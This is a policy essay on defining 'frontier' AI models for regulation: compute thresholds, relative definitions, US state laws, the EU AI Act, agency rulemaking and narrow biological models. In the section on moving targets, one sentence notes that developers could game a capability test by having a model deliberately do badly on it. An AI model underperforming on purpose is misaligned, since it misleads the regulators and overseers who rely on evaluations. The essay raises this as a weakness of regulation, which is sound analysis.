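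A more charitable reader could add the word "other" to the Forum's definition, so that a model must exceed all other existing models. Then only the best model qualifies, and at most one of the Forum's four founders could have had a qualifying model on the market. Alternatively, the reader could take "currently" to mean July 2023. The definition would then be fixed, and more models would meet it over time, as they would under the British definition if its "today" means November 2023.

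The Frontier Model Forum has since corrected the wording. For purposes of membership, *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". Performance can mean results on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The word "other" means that a model is no longer compared with itself, and the 12-month condition keeps a model in the category for a time after a rival overtakes it. If Astra was the first model to beat Sol outright, and counts as widely deployed from September 2026, Sol remains a frontier model until about September 2027.

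The Forum says it made the definition broader than the state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. That is a sensible aim for a membership rule, but in a safety rule the extra year would help only if the danger had passed by the time it ended.

### How an old capability spreads

There is reason to expect the opposite, that a dangerous capability becomes harder to control as it ages. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the training of a model as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and those operations produce a model with performance p, at a rate that depends on the algorithm:

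b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which also benefits the leaders.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, the paper compares GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, with the company Mosaic's claim two years later to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If costs fell at the rate Mosaic's claim implies, an equally good model would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. One company's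 claim is weak evidence of a trend, but even a much slower decline would allow many more developers to build a model as capable as GPT-4.

To show how improving efficiency affects access to a particular ability, "Capability X", Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model that has it. As efficiency improves, the large investor succeeds first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has a much stronger model, perhaps with a new dangerous capability, Y.

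Suppose a large investor trains the first model that can design a dangerous pathogen. A relative definition covers that model while nobody else has the ability. By the time an individual can train a model with the same ability, that model is far behind the frontier, so the rule doesn't cover it, even though nobody is watching the people who can now build one. A fixed definition set at that level of ability covers every model that reaches it, but the regulator then has to find and supervise even developers with modest budgets.

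In the model, everyone's spending stays constant. In practice, the largest companies have increased their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances to themselves, so their lead may grow. Pilz and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so little improvement is left and smaller developers can catch up. At such a ceiling, a relative definition would cover many nearly identical models.

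People can also obtain a capability without paying to train a model that has it. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) include a table of examples, one of which is Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only to approved researchers, but users posted them online within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Developers working independently took longer. DeepMind had a model that beat GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and outside researchers needed two years to reproduce DeepMind's protein predictor AlphaFold 2. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples are not necessarily typical, but say that others commonly match or improve on a new result within one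 to two years.

### Good and bad reasons to release a model

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that the category would change, and called it "dynamic". They wrote that a model may stop qualifying because society has better defences against it or because people understand its risks better. Greater efficiency can bring more models into the category, since it lets developers build dangerous models with less computation. They do not list the arrival of a better model as a reason for an older one to leave the category. They expected that regulators, after identifying dangerous systems, could pick out training runs likely to produce the same capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance".

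The British and Forum definitions classify a model only by how it compares with others, so the complaint that a model stops being covered when better ones appear is much more damaging to them.

A defender of a relative definition could argue that defences improve because the best models improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. If companies had patched every flaw that Sol could find, Sol would no longer be much of a cyber threat, and it would be correct to exclude it from the definition. But someone has to make and install the patches, which can take far longer than finding the flaws.

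Using more capable models to defend against weaker ones may not work at all in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. In the earlier notation, d(t) might keep pace with F(t) in cybersecurity but hardly move in biology, while a general ranking of models has the same cutoff for both.

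A better argument for no longer regulating models once the frontier has passed them is that if anyone can download a model with a given capability, strict duties on the next developer to reach it prevent little harm. Anderljung and colleagues proposed measuring danger by "counterfactual harms", meaning harms that would not have happened without the model. They also thought that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate how the models are used and protect against misuse.

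The existence of stronger models is a good reason to release a weaker one if its dangerous abilities are already public, but not if the stronger models have safeguards that block those abilities. If twenty better models all refuse to help make a nerve agent, a twenty-first that agrees to help is as dangerous as it would be if the other twenty didn't exist. A definition based on rank treats the two situations alike because it depends only on how many models are better, not on who can use them and for what.

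### Lowering the line or raising it

Updating a compute threshold can mean raising or lowering it. Legislators who want to cover a constant level of ability have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while those who want to keep the category small have to raise it as companies train larger models. California's SB 1047 contained a version of each approach within a few months.

The text that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model above that threshold "in 2024", as measured by benchmarks commonly used for leading foundation models. The reference to 2024 fixes the level of ability, but the computation needed to reach that level falls over time. If training efficiency doubled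 every year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would qualify in 2025 and one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the performance clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill.

The clause was hard to apply because no model on the market in 2024 had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model of that size would have scored on benchmarks, and then whether its own model would do as well. Choosing the benchmarks is also difficult, because researchers replace them once models master them, and the models of 2024 may have no scores on the replacements.

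The California Assembly removed the clause after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation. The $100 million cost condition in the final version would have had the opposite effect, raising the amount of compute needed for coverage as computing got cheaper. If a run of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and prices halved every two years, a developer could use nearly 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 without being covered. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but changing the cost figure would have required a new statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither version was tested in practice.

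Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a more mechanical method, a FLOP threshold that falls by formula according to how well new models do on standardized benchmarks. They compared this to the way American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Like the May 2024 clause, the method holds ability constant, but it gives developers a number to check. It also inherits the weaknesses of the benchmarks, including that developers can design models to score well on them, a problem that price indexes don't have.

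The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The grounds for a change include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because smaller training runs can then produce models as capable as those that used to require larger ones. But more efficient hardware lets more developers afford large runs, so the threshold would have to rise if the category is to stay small.

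The Act's underlying test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP will increasingly cover models that are far less capable than those. Pilz and colleagues identify GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If a company released a model in late 2026 with the same capabilities and training computation, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. Maldonado notes that the company could rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Such rebuttals correct for an outdated threshold case by case, but they also bring back the weakness of definitions by rank, because a less capable model can still be dangerous.

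California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The 10^26 threshold is written into the statute, so even if a review finds it out of date, it stays in force until the legislature changes it. New York and Illinois would have to amend their own laws separately, and Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge.

### How fast a federal agency can change a number

Maldonado proposes that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. An agency can normally change a rule more easily than Congress can change a law, but the process can still be slow. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency has to publish the proposed change, take public comments, respond to them, publish a final rule, and then usually wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. For economically significant rules,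 review by a White House office typically adds several months.

*Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates that a rule takes between six months and more than four years to make, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). At the FDA's average pace, an agency that began rewriting its definition when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have finished in September 2026, the month Astra received its Critical rating. A small change to a definition might well take less time.

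An agency can move faster by skipping rulemaking steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the usual waiting period for its October 2023 restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier also describe an agency that relied on this exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm product sales, because it could not predict markets and weather more than a month ahead. An AI regulator could make the same argument about new models, though a court might doubt that their release is as hard to predict as the weather. It would be safer for Congress to explicitly authorize quick updates or let the agency issue a rule first and take comments later.

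Congress also has more freedom than an agency to tie the definition to an outside standard. A federal regulation has to specify which version of a standard it adopts, while a statute can follow later versions automatically. The federal definition of "drug", for example, refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work that its publisher revises. A definition of frontier AI based on regularly updated benchmarks would be easier to defend if Congress wrote the link to them into the statute.

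The courts are a further obstacle. For decades, under the Chevron deference doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today the court would decide for itself which reading of "small" was better.

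"Frontier" is open to the same kind of lawsuit. If Congress passed something like SB 1047's May 2024 clause without saying who sets the equivalent FLOP figure each year, developers could challenge any figure an agency chose. Congress can avoid most of this risk by explicitly giving an agency the power to define the term. A narrow authorization may let the agency adjust the amount of computation but not switch to a different measure. If the authorization is very broad, opponents could argue that Congress has handed over decisions it must make itself.

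These are limits on federal agencies, so they don't apply to the state laws now in force. They would affect the House bill if its final text leaves any part of the definition to an agency.

### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has used a numerical threshold to regulate computing before. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold. The Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid damaging the American computer industry.

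US export controls on computers used a fixed threshold that became outdated, and regulators raised it for commercial reasons. A computer above the original threshold was no less useful to a foreign weapons programme after the change than before. But such computers had become common, so the controls cost American manufacturers more and probably denied foreign buyers less. If models above 10^26 FLOP become common, AI regulators will face the same choice about whether to raise their threshold, and the number of such models will not be evidence that they are safe.

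Eventually the unit stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best". Raising the threshold again could not fix that. The power to revise a threshold, which SB 1047 would have given a California agency, would be equally useless if training compute stopped being a sensible thing to measure.

In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that changes in AI have already outpaced the law more than once. The EU's drafters began with rules for AI systems in particular uses, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models became important. Developers then began to get better results by having models do more computation while answering, which a threshold for training does not count. Leicht also considers laws that would take effect only when AI passes some future test. He argues that a vague test would leave companies unsure whether the law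 applies, while developers could game a specific one, for instance by having a model deliberately do badly on it.

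## Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A compute threshold is useful only if the models trained with the most computation are mostly the ones that can do the most harm. Legislators accepted that assumption largely because the alternative, judging models by their capabilities, was hard to apply. A developer can dispute whether a planned model "could possess dangerous capabilities", but it knows roughly how many operations it plans to use for training.

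### Why legislators chose a number

Heim and Koessler make a detailed case for measuring training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate the total number of operations before training, from the model's design and the amount of data, and check it afterwards against hardware records. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying that by the number of chips and weeks gives the total. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data.

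Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer could lower a model's benchmark score without making it less capable, but cutting compute and changing nothing else produces a weaker model. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. That is true, but chips are expensive enough that developers would look for them anyway. Halving the compute in a $70 million run saves $35 million with or without a law. The extra incentive probably matters only for runs planned just above the threshold.

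Compute also tracks the ability to pay for compliance. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, excluding salaries and experiments. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call rather optimistic. A company that can spend $70 million on one run can presumably afford a risk assessment, and few university laboratories will come near the threshold. Some laws also set separate minimums for revenue or cost. But the ability to pay is unrelated to danger, so a threshold that is very good at identifying firms that can afford the rules could still be bad at identifying the models that need them.

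### A proxy for a proxy

A proxy is something measurable that a rule uses in place of what the rule is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with nested proxies easily become disconnected from their purpose. Heim and Koessler add a step between compute and capability, since compute predicts loss (the model's average error) and loss predicts capability.

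The link between training compute and loss is the best established, since loss falls quite regularly as compute grows. The link between loss and abilities is less predictable, because some abilities get worse with scale or seem to improve suddenly. The link between abilities and danger depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack.

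When compute is related to risk only through a series of imperfect correlations, the overall correlation can be much weaker than any single one. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three steps, each with a correlation of 0.8, and that the relationships are linear and the errors at each step are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

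A law needs training compute only to separate models into two groups, not to rank them all correctly, and models differ in training compute by factors of many thousands. A crude measure can separate a model trained with 10^22 operations from one trained with 10^26, even if it is nearly useless for comparing 8 × 10^25 with 1.2 × 10^26. The argument from nested proxies therefore shows that the laws will misclassify models near the threshold, but not that they will miss dangerous models far below it. To show that, critics need evidence that developers can reach the same capability with a small fraction of the compute.

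### How far the line drifts

Better algorithms and data provide some of that evidence. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his executive order in October 2023 takes C(t) = 10^26 / g^t after t years. The table shows C(t) for three rates, and the last column gives the cost at Heim and Koessler's $7 million per 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | October 2024 | October 2025 | October 2026 | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Cost of the 2026 run |
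|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 25 percent above | $8.8 million |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | A little over a third | $2.6 million |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About one twenty-second | $320,000 |

The European compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the executive order. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, then by late 2025 a model as capable as those the order was meant to cover could be trained with less compute than the European threshold. At sixfold a year, this was possible by early 2025, and at twofold it is still not possible. A tenfold fall over three years requires a yearly rate of about 2.15, the cube root of ten. Some of the evidence points to a rate close to that, so it is uncertain whether such a model would now fall below the European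 threshold.

Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, which implies that costs fell 3.2-fold a year. Part of that came from cheaper hardware. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Other factors would then account for roughly 2.3-fold a year, though this figure rests on one company's claim about one model.

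Larger jumps also happen. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. If that saving came on top of a steady threefold gain, the 2026 figure would be 3.7 × 10^23, close to the sixfold row. Epoch AI calls its estimate rough and says the size of the effect depends on the benchmark. There may be no single rate, because a method that makes models much better at mathematics for the same computation may do little for their knowledge of pathogens.

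### Counting the models above the line

Maldonado argued that the American threshold will cover too much, using a projection from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then distributed compute among the other models in the pattern it had seen since 2010 and counted how many passed 10^26 FLOP. If past trends continue, it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion, gave about 10 and 61 for the same dates. An aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster, gave about 80 and 528.

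These figures cover only "notable" models and do not count post-trained versions separately. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model its developer built from V3, count as one model. A law that counted such versions separately would cover more models than the projection suggests. More models exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had identified 33 public ones by about mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

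Efficiency gains raise the capability of models above the threshold as well as below it, which is a reason for caution about claiming that these models are covered unnecessarily. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^26 operations in October 2026 achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 three years earlier. The models now crossing the American threshold should therefore be more capable than the ones its drafters had in mind. A critic who calls them over-included has to show that this level of capability is less dangerous than people feared in 2023, or that defences have improved enough to handle it.

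The EU's compute threshold is easier to criticise as a stand-in for danger, because Epoch AI's list of models above it includes GPT-4, Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large. The public has used all three for years without the severe harms that the 2023 proposal was about.

Training compute is an objective measure only for those who can see the figure. Many developers do not publish it, so for the same list Epoch AI often had to estimate it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It found only two models above 10^26, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The probable range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on computation they use while answering. This uncertainty is a problem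 for journalists and researchers checking whether a company complies, but not for a regulator with the power to demand records.

### What the line misses

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known case of a leading model that probably took less computation to train than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made extra post-training far more worthwhile. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it didn't have time for the necessary experiments and data collection, with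 competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding. It used a smaller model instead, which still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks.

Outsiders could not tell whether this put GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, outside the American definition, which California enacted a month after the model's release. Epoch AI once estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a smaller training run would be well under the 10^26 threshold. But a footnote in its article on GPT-5 puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. By that comparison, GPT-4.5 was probably over the threshold and GPT-5 could have been on either side.

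The case also weakens a common defence of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those models had consistently been the most advanced. That pattern did not hold for a time in 2025. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. The figures it published in *Trends in AI* in November 2026 still show training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year, but that average goes back to 2020 and could easily hide a dip of a year or so.

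A model can also gain ability after training. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10 percent of its attempts, and a user runs it 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The training compute is the same whether the user runs the model once or 20 times. Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded, which is usually obvious with software attacks. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of training could become less effective for this reason just as new sources of capability appeared.

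Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a different gap in compute thresholds. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses another 3 × 10^24 to generate training text with it, and then trains a small model on that text with 4 × 10^24. The small model's total is 7 × 10^24 if the law counts only the last two steps, which is below both the American and European thresholds, but it exceeds both if the law also counts the large model's training. A recital of the EU Act includes synthetic data generation in the total, but the wording that Heim and Koessler quote doesn't settle whether training the model that generated the data counts too. Epoch AI raises the same question and leaves it open. New York's law no longer explicitly covers distilled models.

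Even ordinary fine-tuning can improve a model more than its share of the training compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually uses around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 2.02 × 10^25 after fine-tuning but might perform like one trained with 10^26 or more. They nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and the extra computation was small. That advice is much less sound now that post-training takes a growing share of compute. The House draft's rule is better because it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although it still counts operations rather than measuring the resulting capabilities.

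These gaps matter most when weaker developers catch up quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI had found that frontier abilities were likely to become widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. Models that small have usually taken much less computation to train, so a law based on training compute may cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss many later ones.

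### Hooker's warning, two years on

Many of these objections appear in a July 2024 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who is also listed as an author of the 2023 proposal. Hooker's later criticism does not contradict that listing, because the paper presented compute only as a starting point and stated that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper argued that none of the policies justified setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26, and that nobody could know whether the threshold was in the right place because researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. It also argued that the laws' rules for counting compute were vague enough for companies to exploit.

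Some of the supporting evidence was weaker than the argument. Hooker pointed out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. But parameter counts don't measure training compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on little. None of the four models is on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, so their ranking would not have changed how any of these laws treated them.

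Hooker's essay correctly warned that training compute misses improvements made while a model is answering, about two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Its observation that no deployed model met the American criterion stayed true for only seven months, until Grok 3. Its complaint about counting rules still applies. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is above 10^26 under the House draft's rule but below it under Heim and Koessler's.

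Hooker's essay did not persuade legislators in California, New York and Illinois, who all put the 10^26 threshold into statute after it appeared. Specialists still take the problem seriously, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the erosion of thresholds by better algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. It is harder to judge whether thresholds have failed to "mitigate risk", as Hooker predicted, because the American state laws are very new and OpenAI identified the danger in Astra by testing it under the company's own framework.

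### A first filter

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk, but disagree about what legislators use it for. They think a threshold should only be an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it should directly trigger. They compare the filter to the first step of an ecological risk assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does.

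Using a compute threshold only as a first filter largely answers the objection that it covers too many models, but barely addresses the objection that it misses dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a threshold selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Regulators can examine those 50 and release the 42 harmless ones with modest effort, but they won't examine the two dangerous models that the threshold missed. The threshold therefore has to be set low, or the law needs another way to cover models below it.

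The EU Act lets the developer of a model above the compute threshold rebut the presumption. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that a distilled model below the threshold can still qualify if benchmarks or other technical tools show high-impact capabilities. According to *Legal Considerations*, exceeding the European threshold is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be covered, whereas exceeding the interim threshold in Biden's order was both sufficient and necessary.

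The EU's route out of the category will probably work better than its route in. A company that wants its model removed has good reason to collect the evidence and bring it to the Commission, but officials have to find the models below the line that belong in the category, because companies have no such incentive to report them. Caputo expected the 10^25 line to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and the Act doesn't make clear which of the many models below the line the office should test.

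American state laws only partly follow the idea of using compute as a filter. They mostly require developers to assess and report risks, which suits a crude measure. But the compute threshold alone determines which models count as frontier models. A developer cannot get a model above 10^26 operations exempted by showing that it is harmless, and a model below the threshold is not covered even if tests show that it is dangerous. A short-lived clause in SB 1047 would have covered models below the threshold if they had equivalent performance.

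### A threshold that falls by formula

Lowering the threshold automatically as efficiency improves, as the 2023 proposal suggests, would cover some of the models that a fixed threshold misses. A regulator would measure the yearly efficiency gain, and one row of the table above would in effect become the law. Developers could plan for it if the regulator published each year's figure well in advance.

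Measuring the efficiency gain is difficult because errors compound. If the true rate is twofold a year and the regulator uses threefold, the threshold will be 3.4 times too low after three years. Over the same period, the difference between threefold and sixfold grows to a factor of eight. Public data are also poorly suited to measuring the gain, which requires knowing both the computation and the performance of each model. Where Epoch AI has estimated a model's computation from its performance, using that estimate to measure efficiency would be circular. The regulator would have to require developers to report their compute, including for models below the threshold.

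A correct formula would create a different problem, because the threshold would no longer reflect the ability to pay, which was one of the main reasons for choosing compute. At the threefold rate, the threshold in October 2026 would be 3.7 × 10^24, and a run of that size costs about $2.6 million at Heim and Koessler's price. At the sixfold rate, a run at the threshold would cost $320,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford. When Epoch AI made its projection in 2025, it already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

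There are also reasons to raise the threshold, which a formula based on efficiency ignores. Heim and Koessler mention evidence that models in a certain range pose little risk, and better defences against misuse. Hooker proposed setting the threshold automatically at a percentile of the models released each year, preferably measured on an index that combines several metrics. This would limit the number of covered models, but nobody knows a year's distribution until the year is over, and a flood of trivial small models would lower the cutoff for everyone else.

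A falling threshold makes the most sense for light duties. Even a university can easily tell a regulator that it is training a model, so a low and slightly inaccurate threshold does limited harm, and it gives officials a list of models to examine. Requiring audits and full safety frameworks at the same threshold would be much harder to justify for a $2.6 million run, because most of the developers covered would have nothing dangerous to report.

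## What "foundation model" leaves out

Under the state laws, training compute matters only if the model is a foundation model. A model trained on one kind of data for one kind of task is outside the definition no matter how much compute its training used. The definition also leaves out what surrounds a model, such as the software that lets it use tools, although this can greatly change what the model can do.

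### Dangerous models that are not general

Anderljung and colleagues left dangerous narrow models to other laws because the people who build these models intend the harm or can foresee it. In a footnote, they add that this makes it much easier to hold the builders liable. They also say that existing laws should already cover such work and that, where the laws clearly don't, changing them would be "appropriate and urgent". The exclusion therefore leaves a gap wherever legislators have not passed those other laws.

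The argument from intent doesn't fit well with the paper's own example, the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. A company that builds such a tool to find medicines has no harmful intent for a court to find. Liability also comes only after the harm, and an engineered pandemic would be just as hard to remedy if the pathogen came from a narrow model.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes biological design tools, the models that cause most concern here. These tools, such as AlphaFold, predict, simulate and engineer biological molecules. Someone could use them to design new pathogens or toxins, or to alter a dangerous DNA sequence just enough that it no longer matches the prohibited sequences screeners look for. Anderljung and colleagues wanted more targeted regulation for narrow models. Screening DNA orders is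 an obvious candidate, but biological design tools might help people get around it.

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration counted narrow AI with harmful capabilities as frontier AI, alongside general-purpose models, although the British discussion paper for the same summit excluded AlphaFold. Under the declaration, frontier systems must match or exceed the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify which models a narrow system should be compared with. This makes the test hard to apply to AlphaFold, even though it may be the best protein predictor in the world.

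Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for biology. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the order's interim reporting rule covered models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of that size costs about $70,000. Many of the biological models covered by the interim rule would probably not have met the order's main definition, which required a model to be trained on broad data and applicable across a wide range of contexts. The order is no longer in force, and California, New York and Illinois did not adopt the lower threshold.

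Suppose a university trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion letters of DNA to design proteins for vaccines. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The training would cost about $420,000.

| Rule | Is the DNA model covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule | Yes | Six times the biological threshold |
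| 2023 proposal | Probably not | Narrow, unless genomes count as broad data |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | Less than 1 percent of 10^26 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Produces no language, images or video |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is out of scope if it can do nothing else, and so is a model of weather or physical systems. A model that doesn't meet these criteria can still qualify if it is unusually general, but a DNA model that is extremely good at one dangerous task would not qualify.

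The answer for the 2023 proposal is uncertain because it is unclear how broad a model's data and range of tasks must be for it to count as a "foundation model". A biologist might say that genomes from thousands of species are broad data, and that predicting mutations and designing enzymes are very different tasks. Sources also differ on image generators. A definition that Anderljung and colleagues quote lists DALL-E as a foundation model, the British discussion paper excludes DALL-E 3 as narrow, and the Commission counts text-to-image models as general-purpose but excludes models that only generate music.

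Legislators could close much of this gap by restoring the biological threshold. Because the threshold would also cover harmless models, such as one trained on crop genomes, it suits a light duty like the reporting that Biden's order required. A university with a $70,000 training run could file a report but could hardly afford an external audit.

### One model, two scores

A foundation model's abilities also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions while it works. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports an unusually large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, in a harness that used features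 designed by OpenAI.

The harnesses differed mainly in memory. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. Both scores are Astra's best across several reasoning-effort settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

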